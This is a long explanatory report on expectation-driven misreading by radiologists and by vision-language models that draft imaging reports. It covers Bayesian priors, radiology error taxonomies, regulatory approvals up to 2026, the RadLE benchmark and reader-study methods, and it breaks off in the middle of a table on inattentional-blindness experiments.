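# Expectation-driven misreading by radiologists and by medical imaging AI

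## How radiologists and vision-language models read an image

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT and MRI scans, and other medical images, and report their findings to the doctor who requested the examination. Sometimes a report describes what the radiologist expected instead of what the image shows. For example, a radiologist asked about pneumonia may see that the lungs are clear and fail to mention a plainly visible broken rib. Vision-language models, which are AI models that take images and text as input and respond in text, can now draft these reports too. They can fail in a way that looks similar, by giving the usual answer to an unusual image. Both failures are called expectation-driven misreading. The term needs a careful definition because relying on expectation is usually the right thing to do.

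### From request to report

Radiologists form expectations about an image before they see it. The request form contains a question ("cough for three weeks, pneumonia?"), and the patient's record includes earlier scans, reports and operations. In *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging*, Iannessi, Beaumont and colleagues (2024) include all of this, along with the radiologist's training and experience, in the prior, which is what the radiologist considers likely before looking at the image. They give the example of a coughing patient with a known, advancing cancer whose scan shows spots in the lung. The spots could be metastases or inflammation, and the radiologist has to use what they know about the patient to decide between the two because the image alone doesn't show which is present.

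Missing history can do as much harm as misleading history. In another of their cases, a radiologist reading a follow-up scan of a 53-year-old with melanoma mistook a defect in the breastbone for a metastasis. Surgeons had cut through the breastbone to stabilise the spine, but nobody had told the radiologist.

A radiologist forms a first impression of an image in a single glimpse. Wu and Wolfe (2019) call this the "gist" in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, a review of studies that record where readers look. The radiologist then searches the image, with the eyes jumping about four times a second and taking in only a small area at each stop. In one experiment in the review, observers saw chest X-rays for 300 milliseconds, about the length of one stop. They found half as many lung nodules (small round spots) when the nodule lay five degrees away from the point they were looking at.

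Radiologists do not look at every part of an image, and Wu and Wolfe argue that they should not. Experts learn which parts to skip, much as someone looking for a pepper grinder does not check the kitchen floor. In one study, radiologists searched on average only 26% of the lung tissue, but that part held 75% of the nodules. Expectation therefore affects where radiologists look, well before they make any decision. As a result, they may miss an abnormality in an unexpected place, and they cannot be relied on to notice afterwards which areas they skipped. When experimenters asked people where they had just looked in a photograph, their answers were no better than their guesses about where someone else would have looked.

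Clinicians can look at an abnormality without recognising it, or recognise it without reporting it. Kundel, Nodine and Carmody, whose work Wu and Wolfe describe, tracked clinicians' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for nodules. In about 30% of misses the eyes never landed on the nodule, in 25% they landed on it only briefly, and in the remaining 45% the clinician looked at it for a long time or repeatedly but still did not report it. This suggests that many misses happen at the decision stage, although it assumes that a long gaze is a sign of suspicion. Radiology's error categories similarly distinguish failing to notice a finding from explaining it away.

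### From pixels to words

*Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging* (Muneer, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a vision-language model as one trained on images and text together so that it represents both in compatible form. Models that write reports commonly have three parts.

An image encoder cuts the picture into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers. An encoder that accepts 336 by 336 pixels, with squares 14 pixels wide, produces 24 × 24 = 576 lists. A digital chest X-ray usually has more than 2,000 pixels on each side, so shrinking it to fit can erase a hairline fracture. Newer models take larger images or cut them into tiles, which reduces this loss of detail.

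A projection, often a small network, then converts each list into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the X-ray as a sequence of word-like entries, alongside the question and any history the user has supplied.

The language model produces the answer one word (or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word, given the image entries, the supplied text and the words it has already written:

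P(report | image, text) = P(word 1 | image, text) × P(word 2 | word 1, image, text) × …

The software writes its draft one word at a time, picking a probable next word at each step. After "The heart is", the word "normal" scores highly for almost any chest X-ray, because so many reports continue that way.

A vision-language model can acquire a prior from its training. Deepnoid, a South Korean company, trained its report-drafting model M4CXR on more than 10 million chest X-rays and their reports, according to Edaily (2026). A model trained on that many reports learns how often each finding occurs and which phrases tend to appear together. A prior can also come from the text supplied with a scan. Harrison.ai's drafting software takes in the clinical history, previous reports and earlier images along with the current scan, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*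 (2026). The draft itself also acts as a prior on what follows, since a model that has opened a report with "no acute abnormality" is less likely to mention a collapsed lung a few sentences later.

Designs vary. KARA-CXR, another Korean drafting model, combines a classifier that detects anomalies with a separate caption generator, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*. But the common design does not require the language model to give the image any particular weight. Training favours the correct next word however the model arrives at it, so when the surrounding text predicts that word well, training does little to make the model use the image. The model can therefore produce a fluent, plausible report with almost no information from the image.

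### Sensitivity, specificity and threshold

Suppose a radiologist reads 200 chest X-rays, 100 with a nodule and 100 without. The radiologist reports a nodule on 90 of the X-rays that have one and on 30 of those that don't. Sensitivity is the share of X-rays with the finding on which the reader reports it, here 90%. Specificity is the share of X-rays without the finding on which the reader reports none, here 70%. A stricter colleague reports a nodule on 70 of the X-rays that have one and on 10 of those that don't, for a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%.

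The two readers have different thresholds, meaning they need different amounts of evidence before saying that a finding is present. Their discrimination, the ability to tell cases with the finding from cases without it, is the same. Discrimination improves only when one of the two percentages can rise without the other falling. Researchers often express it as the area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader gives a higher suspicion score to a random case with the finding than to a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

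Iannessi and colleagues point out that the trade-off between misses and false alarms is unavoidable wherever healthy and diseased patients can look alike on a scan. The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Radiologists will accept more false alarms if their priority is to avoid missing a cancer, or more misses if it is to spare patients needless biopsies.

### Why using a prior is normally right

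The strength of a sign is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the sign is among people with the disease than among people without it. If an ambiguous shadow appears in 50% of people with a disease and 5% of people without it, its likelihood ratio is 10.

Suppose 1,000 people have a routine check and 2% of them are ill. The shadow appears in 10 of the 20 ill people (50%) and 49 of the 980 healthy ones (5%), so 10 of the 59 people with a shadow, or 17%, have the disease. At the same rates, among 1,000 patients whose symptoms already put the chance of disease at 30%, the shadow appears in 150 ill and 35 healthy people, so 81% of those with a shadow have the disease. The same shadow should therefore be read differently in the two groups. A radiologist who ignored the starting chance and called every such shadow disease would be wrong 49 times out of 59 at the routine check.

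Bayes' rule gives the general form. Odds after seeing the sign equal odds before seeing it times the likelihood ratio. For the routine check that is 2/98 × 10, or about 0.2, which is again 17%. With a much stronger sign the starting chance hardly matters:

| Starting chance of disease | After an ambiguous shadow (ratio 10) | After a decisive sign (ratio 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 95% |
| 30% | 81% | 99.8% |

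At a routine check, a reader may start with a 2% probability of disease and then see a decisive sign that should raise it to 95%. A reader who still writes "normal" because disease is rare in such people has let the expectation overrule the evidence, which is an error by the reader's own estimates.

A reader's expectation affects how strong a sign must be before they report disease. If they report disease whenever it is more likely than not, they need a sign with a likelihood ratio above 49 when the starting chance is 2%, but only above about 2.3 when it is 30%. A change in expectation alone can therefore make a reader stricter or more lenient without changing their discrimination, and this is not in itself a fault. The threshold also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing the disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, anything above a 10% chance is worth reporting, which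 now includes the 17% shadow.

In practice, radiologists seldom know the likelihood ratio of a finding, and the ratio may differ between groups, for instance because patients with symptoms tend to have larger and more obvious disease.

### What counts as expectation-driven misreading

An expectation-driven misreading is a wrong reading in which the deciding evidence was visible, the answer matched what the reader expected, and a different expectation would have changed the answer. A clear example is a radiologist who misses a visible, decisive sign on a routine check but would have reported it if the request had mentioned sudden breathlessness.

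The most important part of the definition is the requirement that the deciding evidence be visible. A radiologist may call the ambiguous shadow probably harmless in one of the 10 ill people at the routine check whose X-ray showed nothing else. That answer is wrong, matches expectation, and would have been different for a patient with symptoms. But nothing on the film could settle the question, and the radiologist judged the probabilities correctly. If such cases counted, a large share of all missed rare disease would be classed as reasoning failures. The melanoma patient's breastbone is excluded for a related reason. The deciding fact was an operation missing from the information the radiologist had, so Iannessi and colleagues class the case as an error of data.

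An error is expectation-driven only if a different expectation would have changed the answer. This also excludes misses by a trainee who has never learned to recognise a sign or a model that cannot detect it, since both will miss it whatever the request says. For a model, the sign should also be visible in the image the encoder receives. If a fracture disappears when the software shrinks the image, the error comes from lost data, even if the model then gives the expected answer.

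### What clinics were using by late 2026

Most AI in radiology departments is of an older kind, the single-purpose detector, which looks for one finding or a fixed list and returns a mark or a score. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara won European certification for detection software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist looking at them, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*.

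A product that uses new technology can still be a detector. That same month, the FDA cleared a chest X-ray product from DeepHealth built on a foundation model, meaning a model pretrained on broad data as a base for many uses. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), the product detects and locates suspected abnormalities.

This difference affects testing. A detector's score has a cut-off that somebody chose and can change. A drafted report has no adjustable cut-off, and a finding to which the model assigns a 17% chance will often be absent from the text. Developers usually validate a detector on its sensitivity for a single finding, but a draft can name thousands, which makes specificity pressing too, according to an article in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA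 acknowledged that testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs may be impractical for generative devices, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026).

Drafting reports is the use closest to routine practice. Kim (2026) reports in *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval* that South Korea's regulator approved M4CXR in June 2026 to write preliminary chest X-ray reports covering 41 types of finding. The approval rests on a retrospective trial at several hospitals, in which the company found that the drafts' rate of incorrect diagnoses was no worse than radiologists'. Commercial sales were beginning in July. Korean chest radiologists have been more cautious. For the 2025 position statement *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Drafting of Chest X-Ray Reports*, 20 of them tried drafting software on 60 cases. They reached positive consensus only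 for health screening, where they accepted the tool as reliable and accepted its use in hospitals whose radiologists validate every report.

In the United States no generative device of any sort had FDA authorisation. A government spokesperson confirmed this to MedTech Dive after the August paper, when the total of authorised AI devices had passed 1,500. Several drafting products do hold the agency's "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review and does not permit sale:

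- Cognita's chest X-ray model, which Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*, describes as reportedly the first in radiology, in March
- First Read, also for chest X-rays, announced by its maker Aidoc (2026) in June
- Harrison.ai's drafting software in November, which the company labels as for investigational use only

American practices can nonetheless buy drafting tools such as HOPPR's Presto, which went on sale in June 2026. Presto puts findings from the AI models a practice has selected into the radiologist's template, according to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026). Whether a vision-language model handles the image therefore depends on which models the practice chooses. It is disputed when vision-language models sold for diagnostic image analysis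 count as medical devices, and Mosaic Clinical Technologies has petitioned the FDA to clarify this. Mosaic argues that they do count, even if the buyer trains them further before use, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners unit Mosaic petitions FDA on imaging AI regulation*. Mosaic has an interest in the outcome because Cognita is its own AI unit.

Triage, or deciding whose scan a radiologist should read first, has mostly been done with detectors, but drafted reports can also be used for it. Researchers at one institution used a generative model in the live workflow to draft reports for all plain radiographs, and examined whether the wording of the drafts could identify patients with a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) so that their scans could be read urgently.

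Question answering has the least regulatory backing. Muneer and colleagues review a long series of research models that answer clinical questions about images, but the Korean approval covers drafts, and the FDA has authorised no generative AI. General-purpose chatbots will answer questions about an uploaded scan, and MedTech Dive notes that they are currently outside the FDA's remit.

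## Deciding whether a misreading came from expectation

Expectation-driven misreadings are hard to identify in practice because the radiologist's thinking is usually not recorded. A department reviewing a missed fracture typically has only the images, the request form and the report. Radiologists have classified their errors since the mid-20th century, and a reviewer can use their categories to rule expectation out in some cases and suspect it in others.

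### How radiologists came to classify their errors

From the late 1940s, the radiologist Garland showed that even experienced colleagues overlook abnormalities that are visible on the film. The prevailing view had been that disagreements between radiologists came from ignorance, negligence or poor images, according to *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* (Burti, Zotti and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the history of human radiology for vets. Error rates seem to have changed little since. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2023) puts them at about 30% of abnormal examinations and 3.5–4.5% of all examinations. The two figures are compatible. If 130 of 1,000 examinations are abnormal and radiologists err on 30% of those, they make 39 errors, or 3.9% of the total, even with no errors on normal scans.

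In their eye-tracking work, Kundel and Nodine sorted misses into three kinds by how long the reader looked at the abnormality: search errors (not at all), recognition errors (briefly) and decision errors (at length). A department without eye-tracking records can't tell them apart, because in all three cases the report omits the finding.

Later classifications therefore rely on what reviewers can establish afterwards. In 1992, Renfrew and co-authors classified 182 cases from conferences where radiologists at a US university hospital discussed problem cases. According to Brady's *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (2016), the most common categories were missed abnormalities and faulty reasoning. In 2014, Kim and Mansfield extended the scheme using 1,269 errors from eight years of similar conferences at a US Army medical centre. Of these errors, 54% were on plain X-rays.

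Kim and Mansfield's scheme is now the most widely used. One of its 12 categories, complications of invasive procedures, does not involve reading images. The table gives the other 11, with the shares reported by Brady and by Iannessi and colleagues. The last column, which is not part of Kim and Mansfield's scheme, applies the definition of expectation-driven misreading to each category.

| Category | What happened | Share of errors | Expectation-driven? |
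|---|---|---|---|
| Under-reading | The report omits a visible abnormality | 42% | Possibly |
| Satisfaction of search | The radiologist finds one abnormality and misses another | 22% | Likely |
| Faulty reasoning | The radiologist attributes a finding to the wrong cause | 9% | Possibly |
| Location | The radiologist misses an abnormality outside the area of interest, often at the edge of the scan | 7% | Possibly |
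| Satisfaction of report | The radiologist repeats an earlier report's conclusion | 6% | Likely |
| Prior examination | The radiologist does not consult earlier scans | 5% | Usually not |
| Lack of knowledge | The radiologist notices a finding but does not know what it means | 3% | No |
| History | The clinical information is wrong or incomplete | 2% | Usually not |
| Technique | The scan is poor or of the wrong kind | 2% | No |
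| Over-reading | The radiologist gives a finding more importance than it deserves | 1% | Possibly |
| Poor communication | A correct report fails to reach or inform the doctor | 0.08% | No |

Satisfaction of search and satisfaction of report account for 28% of the errors. A radiologist who stops searching after finding one abnormality has in effect assumed that there are no others, and one who repeats an earlier report has assumed that it was right. About 12% of the errors fall into categories where expectation is usually not the cause. The remaining 59% may or may not have come from expectation, so we can't tell from these figures how common expectation-driven misreading is.

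The more familiar division into perceptual errors (60–80% of the total, according to Brady) and interpretive errors (20–40%) cannot show whether expectation caused a misreading either. A request about pneumonia may lead a radiologist to fail to notice a rib fracture, or to notice it and dismiss it as an old injury. Kim and Mansfield's figures roughly fit this division when sorted as in *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* (Onder, Yarasir and colleagues, 2021). The perceptual categories then add up to 71% and the interpretive ones to 13%. Another 13% (prior examination, history and satisfaction of report) can be either, depending on the case.

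Iannessi and colleagues proposed a simpler scheme in 2024, the DAC framework. It sorts errors by the stage at which they occur, which can be data (D), analysis (A) or communication (C), and divides analysis into detecting a finding and characterising it. This is a useful first step because most errors of data or communication are not expectation-driven. The term "cognitive" can cause confusion, however. Iannessi and colleagues use it for all analysis errors, including failures of detection, and put these at up to 80% of errors. Brady's figure is 20–40% because he uses the term only for interpretive errors.

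### Anchoring, premature closure and framing

Kim and Mansfield's list does not include anchoring, premature closure or framing, three of the best-known forms of expectation-driven error. These terms describe causes, and reviewers apply them to errors they have already classed as under-reading or faulty reasoning.

Anchoring means settling on a first impression and then discounting evidence against it. Onder and colleagues describe a 10-year-old girl whose left lung had collapsed after a road accident. The on-call radiologist diagnosed a torn airway. A clinician called to say that inserting her breathing tube had been difficult, and asked whether a blockage could explain the scan. The radiologist rejected the idea. He then read that torn airways usually come with other severe chest injuries, which the girl did not have, but he looked for exceptional cases that supported his diagnosis. By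 the second day after admission, her lung had largely re-expanded, which made a tear unlikely.

Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before considering the alternatives. In another of their cases, a man with advanced stomach cancer had a thickened abdominal lining. The radiologist concluded that the cancer had spread there and overlooked a displaced feeding tube that was leaking nutrients into the abdomen.

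Framing means reaching a different conclusion because of how somebody presented the case. Zhang and colleagues describe a woman whose gynaecologist had diagnosed an ovarian tumour. The radiologist agreed, although the mass was a bowel tumour and the scan showed large vessels from the bowel's blood supply feeding it. Zhang and colleagues classify this case as attribution bias, which is closely related to framing and involves stereotypes about which patients get which diseases.

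### Four questions and a missed hip fracture

A reviewer can combine these schemes into four questions, in this order:

1. Was the deciding finding visible on the images the radiologist had?
2. Did the radiologist notice it?
3. What did the radiologist expect?
4. Did the wrong answer match that expectation?

If the finding was not visible, the error was not expectation-driven and the reviewer can stop. If it was visible, failing to notice it was a perceptual error, while noticing it but misjudging it was an interpretive one. Expectation can cause both. Where possible, evidence of what the radiologist expected should come from documents that existed before the reading, such as the request form and earlier reports.

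Onder and colleagues describe a case that suits these questions because someone asked the radiologist for his account. A woman came to an emergency department with pain in both hips after falling down stairs. The on-call radiologist read her X-ray and pelvic CT as normal, but she had a fracture of the right femoral neck, the short length of bone just below the hip joint. The broken ends had been driven into each other, which shortened the neck and produced a bright line on the CT.

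The fracture line and the shortening were both visible, at least to reviewers who knew about the fracture, but the radiologist reported neither. He said afterwards that he had not expected a bright fracture line, so this looks like a perceptual error. Onder and colleagues class it as under-reading with inattentional blindness.

The question about expectation is harder. Hip pain after a fall makes a fracture more likely, so the answer "normal" went against what the request should have led him to expect. But by his account, he expected a fracture to look like a dark line, as fractures usually do, and he was looking for one that wasn't there. In that sense, the wrong answer did match his expectation.

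This makes expectation a plausible cause, but looking for dark lines does not explain why he also missed the shortened bone. The definition also requires that a different expectation would have changed the answer, and nobody tested that. A department could remind half of a group of radiologists who don't know the case that fractures can appear bright, then show the whole group the same CT mixed in with others. If the reminded half found the fracture more often, the result would show that the expectation can cause such a miss, though not that it caused this one.

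In a contrasting case from Zhang and colleagues, a man had shoulder pain three days after an injury, and the radiologist reported his X-ray as normal, missing a faint, dark fracture line where bones overlapped. The request suggested a fracture, and the line looked the way fracture lines usually do. Zhang and colleagues blame the overlap and careless reading, and nothing suggests that expectation played a part.

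### Where the questions give unreliable answers

Even judgments about whether an abnormality was visible are subject to hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how a case turned out to believe, falsely, that they would have predicted it. Brady cites a 1993 study by Harvey and colleagues of women with breast cancer who had had earlier mammograms. Reviewers identified signs of cancer on the earlier mammograms in 41% of cases when they read them blind, and in 75% when they knew about the later findings. A department that relies on reviewers who know the outcome could therefore ask why a radiologist missed something that most colleagues would have missed too.

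Blind review, by contrast, underestimates how visible a cancer was, because blind reviewers can overlook a visible cancer for the same reasons the original radiologist did. A reasonable compromise is to have several radiologists read the case blind, mixed in with normal cases, and to count the finding as visible if a fair share of them report it.

A reviewer also needs to know that the original answer was wrong. Brady describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which three experienced radiologists reread 60 abdominal and pelvic CT scans, half of which they had reported themselves. They had major disagreements with 26% of their colleagues' reports and 32% of their own. A second reading that differs from the first is therefore weak evidence of error. Burti and colleagues point out that agreement proves little either, since both readers may have made the same mistake. Biopsy, surgery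 or the later course of the illness gives better evidence when available.

Selection distorts the percentages because Renfrew's and Kim and Mansfield's collections contain only errors that somebody discovered and brought to a conference. Only one of Kim and Mansfield's 1,269 errors (0.08%) was classed as poor communication, and Iannessi and colleagues think this understates the problem. Errors of satisfaction of report may also go unnoticed for years, because each new report agrees with the last.

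The shares also don't measure the risk of each kind of error. Satisfaction of search accounted for 22% of errors, but that doesn't mean finding one abnormality causes a radiologist to miss the next one 22% of the time. Some of those second abnormalities were hard to see, and the radiologist would have missed them anyway. Only experiments that add or remove the first abnormality can separate those misses from the ones it caused.

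Reviewers disagree about how to classify satisfaction of report. Iannessi and colleagues treat it as a failure of detection, Zhang and colleagues treat it as a cognitive error, and Onder and colleagues say it depends on the case.

The most serious weakness of bias labels is that they name a cause nobody observed. Zhang and colleagues describe a man with a lump in the tail of his pancreas. The radiologist diagnosed a neuroendocrine tumour, which is relatively common there, but surgery revealed misplaced spleen tissue. Zhang and colleagues call this error "zebra retreat", meaning that the radiologist backed away from a rare diagnosis that the evidence supported. The lump resembled the spleen on every MRI sequence. But under Bayes' rule, preferring the more common diagnosis is correct unless the contrary evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how often a neuroendocrine tumour looks like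 spleen on all those sequences. If it often does, the radiologist may have judged the odds correctly and been unlucky.

### Radiology's Last Exam

Researchers have since applied the same labels to AI. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) collected 50 difficult cases, each a single X-ray, CT or MRI image with no clinical history. They asked four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five general-purpose models for the single most specific diagnosis, with half marks for a partly correct one. The radiologists scored 83%, the trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason made almost no difference.

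Models improved quickly after that. In November 2025, the same group tested Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on the same cases and reported the result in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. The model scored 51% through the web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the developer interface.

A second version, RadLE 2.0, followed in 2026 with 200 cases and 16 models. Readers now rate their confidence in each answer and may say that they don't know, which scores zero. A confident answer earns full points if it is correct and loses as many if it is wrong. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists.

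This progress affects how to classify a model's errors. Many of the failures behind GPT-5's 30% may have involved diseases it could not recognise. When a model gets a kind of case right most of the time, its occasional misses are more likely to have come from expectation.

The RadLE team announced an error taxonomy for the new version, but the published taxonomy dates from 2025. Radiologists and cognitive psychologists built the published one by reading the models' reasoning traces, the text a model generates before its answer. They drew on Kim and Mansfield and on Onder and colleagues. They left out errors that depend on the patient's history or earlier scans because the models had neither. This exclusion also removes satisfaction of report and most other ways a request or record creates an expectation.

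The taxonomy has three main groups:

- **Perceptual errors:** missing a finding, reporting one that isn't there, or putting it in the wrong place.
- **Interpretive errors:** attributing a finding to the wrong cause, or premature closure.
- **Communication errors:** a final answer that contradicts the findings in the trace.

Four bias labels can be added to any of these. Datta and colleagues illustrate each with a case from GPT-5, and each case has at least one other possible explanation:

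| Bias label | What GPT-5 did | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring or confirmation | Started from displaced hips, noted signs of an underdeveloped thigh bone, then returned to a displacement diagnosis | It recognised the rarer condition too weakly to prefer it |
| Availability | Diagnosed mostly pneumonia, pulmonary embolism and other acute conditions in patients with rare malformations of the lung's blood vessels and other disorders | It could not recognise the rare conditions |
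| Inattentional | Discussed an artefact in the spleen and omitted signs of cirrhosis and swollen veins in the oesophagus | It could not detect those signs |
| Framing | Identified two abnormal joins between bones in the foot but reported only one | The prompt demanded a single diagnosis, and it complied |

Given an abnormal chest X-ray, GPT-5 listed a narrow heart and flattened diaphragms, which are signs of over-inflated lungs, and then concluded that the X-ray was normal. Datta and colleagues class this as a communication error and give it no bias label, but it is one of the best candidates for an expectation-driven misreading. The model had already written down the deciding evidence, yet it gave the usual answer for chest X-rays.

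### What would justify a bias label

A label such as "anchoring" can describe just a pattern in the text, here keeping an early diagnosis despite contrary findings. The trace itself is enough to support that description. Datta and colleagues claim little more, since they describe the patterns as observed tendencies and say they have not established the mechanisms.

The labels are loose even as descriptions. GPT-5 failed to diagnose a case of appendicitis, and the group's November report attributes this partly to premature closure, saying that the model jumped quickly to unrelated diagnoses. But the report also says that in the trace the model debated at length between two kinds of bowel obstruction, switched to Crohn's disease, and then reluctantly returned to obstruction. It adds that the model could not reliably find the appendix, which may be enough to explain the error. In a separate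 review, two radiologists assigned causes to another set of model errors, and their agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.078, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Using the label as an explanation requires much more evidence, because it implies that something in the model works like the human bias. It may also imply that remedies for radiologists, such as a reminder to consider alternatives, will work on models. A trace is weak evidence of a similar mechanism because it is part of the model's output and may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

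In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) tested whether models make the same mistakes as people, as they might if they shared human biases. They gave 12 configurations of GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 models 839 multiple-choice questions from Spain's entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy, and examined 672 wrong answers. The models chose the wrong option most popular with human candidates about as often as a baseline weighted by how plausible each option was (1.25 percentage points less often, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.53 less to 2.19 more). This doesn't support the idea of shared biases, but it doesn't rule them out. Presumably few of the questions tested the reading of scans, and a model and a person could both anchor on a first impression but make different mistakes because their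 impressions differed.

A better test is to change the expectation and see whether the answer changes. This is easier with a model than with a radiologist, who may remember the case. For the foot, a reviewer could run GPT-5 again and ask for every abnormality. If it reported both joins, the request for a single diagnosis probably caused the omission. For the lung malformations, the reviewer could add a history that makes them likely. If the model still answered "pneumonia", it probably could not recognise them. If it switched to the right diagnosis, it might have recognised them the first time, or it might just be repeating the hint. To find out which, the reviewer could give it the same history with a scan that shows no malformation.

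## Measuring what radiologists miss when they are looking for something else

In a reader study, several readers interpret the same cases under controlled conditions. To test whether expectation causes misreadings, researchers change what the radiologists in these studies expect.

### How a reader study works

Researchers first choose the cases and establish the truth about each one. Chen, James and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring performance in the interpretation of chest radiographs*, gave 14 radiologists 30 chest X-rays, 11 normal and 19 abnormal. Biopsies had confirmed all the cancers, and the patients with normal or benign X-rays had at least two years of follow-up imaging. Burti and colleagues warn against using a consensus of readers as the reference standard instead, because readers can make the same mistake.

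Ideally, the same radiologists read the same X-rays under each condition. If two groups read different X-rays, a difference in their results may only mean that one group was more skilled or had easier X-rays. But a radiologist may remember an X-ray from the first session, so researchers leave a gap between sessions, called a washout period, often of several weeks. They also have half of the radiologists start with each condition, so that practice affects both conditions equally.

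Readers usually rate their confidence that an image is abnormal instead of answering yes or no. From these ratings, researchers can calculate the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which separates how well readers distinguish abnormal images from normal ones from how readily they call an image abnormal. But a rating of the whole image can be correct for the wrong reason, as when a radiologist misses a cancer in the right lung but calls the X-ray abnormal because of a harmless shadow in the left. Manning, Ethell and Donovan avoided this problem in *Detection or decision errors?* by using a method called AFROC (alternate free-response ROC). Readers mark and rate each suspicious spot, and a mark counts as a hit only if it is close enough to a real lesion. The AFROC curve plots the share of lesions found against the share of images with a false alarm.

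Readers may behave differently in a laboratory. *Reducing risk in the emergency department* examined the preliminary readings that radiographers, the staff who take X-rays, made during ordinary hospital shifts. Their sensitivity was 71%, lower than in any of five earlier studies (74–95%), and their specificity was 98%, higher than in any of them (51–92%). The earlier studies used hand-picked radiographers and cases, and several took place under exam-like conditions. Better readers could explain the earlier studies' higher sensitivity but not their lower specificity. A lower threshold for calling an image abnormal would explain both, and people may well adopt one when they know they are being tested and that many of the cases are abnormal.

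It's hard to say whether experiments overstate or understate how often radiologists miss unexpected findings at work. Radiologists may be more alert in an experiment, but the experimenter may also give them an unusually narrow task, such as clicking only on lung nodules, which would make them miss more.

### Finding one abnormality and missing another

Kevin Berbaum and colleagues at the University of Iowa developed the standard experiment on satisfaction of search. They take chest X-rays, some of which show a real abnormality, and make a copy of each with a simulated lung nodule added. The same radiologists read both versions. A miss counts as satisfaction of search only if the radiologist reports the real abnormality on the original and misses it on the copy. This excludes abnormalities that the radiologist would have missed even without the nodule.

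In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues examined whether observers who missed a second abnormality had failed to recognise it or had recognised it and decided not to report it. They had 20 observers read 58 X-rays twice and say aloud what they were attending to.

The early studies used film and found that adding a nodule made radiologists less accurate at detecting other abnormalities. *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (2015) repeated the experiment with digital images and found a different result. Twenty radiologists read 64 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal, with and without an added nodule. The nodule didn't reduce accuracy on the other abnormalities, but it made the radiologists more reluctant to report them.

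An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that without the nodule a radiologist reports an abnormality on 24 of the 32 abnormal X-rays and on 8 of the 32 normal ones. The table gives two ways in which adding a nodule could produce the same five extra misses:

| | Abnormal X-rays reported (of 32) | False alarms (of 32) | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the nodule | 24 | 8 | |
| With the nodule, as in the digital study | 19 | 4 | Threshold |
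| With the nodule, as in the film studies | 19 | 8 | Discrimination |

An unreported abnormality is no better for the patient if the cause was a higher threshold for reporting. But a higher threshold also produces fewer false alarms, so it's less clear that the radiologist has done anything wrong. The radiologist might reasonably decide that a faint scar no longer matters once there is a possible cancer to report. The higher threshold would be harder to defend as a judgment about probabilities, since finding one abnormality doesn't generally make others less likely.

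*The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography* (2017) describes the same contrast between the film studies and the recent ones. It tested whether the threshold shift also occurs in tired readers by having another 20 radiologists read 64 images at or near the end of a working day.

Even software that detects one kind of abnormality perfectly may do nothing to help radiologists find others. In *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum and Caldwell gave radiologists prompts that always marked the lung nodule and nothing else. The satisfaction-of-search effect did not differ significantly from that in earlier experiments (P = 0.52). Radiologists' thresholds for reporting other abnormalities were, if anything, stricter with the prompts (P = 0.052), which the researchers think may mean that they searched less.

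### Missing what nobody mentioned

Radiologists in the Iowa experiments knew to look for abnormalities of any kind. Experiments on inattentional blindness instead test whether participants notice something they have no reason to look for. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) sets three requirements for such an experiment. The object must be entirely unexpected, participants must be able to complete the assigned task without noticing it, and the researchers must measure noticing directly, for example by asking participants.

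These requirements rule out the usual reader-study design. Once a radiologist has noticed one strange object, or an experimenter has asked about it, the next one is no longer unexpected. Each reader can contribute only one answer, so a precise result takes many readers. At the end of some experiments, researchers show the image again and ask people to look for the object, to confirm that it was visible.

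In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe published the best-known radiology experiment on this problem. They asked 24 radiologists to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) did not notice the gorilla, although more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. Because the sample was small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 93%.

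The table gives this result and others that Hults and colleagues review:

| Readers | Task | Unexpected item | Share who missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
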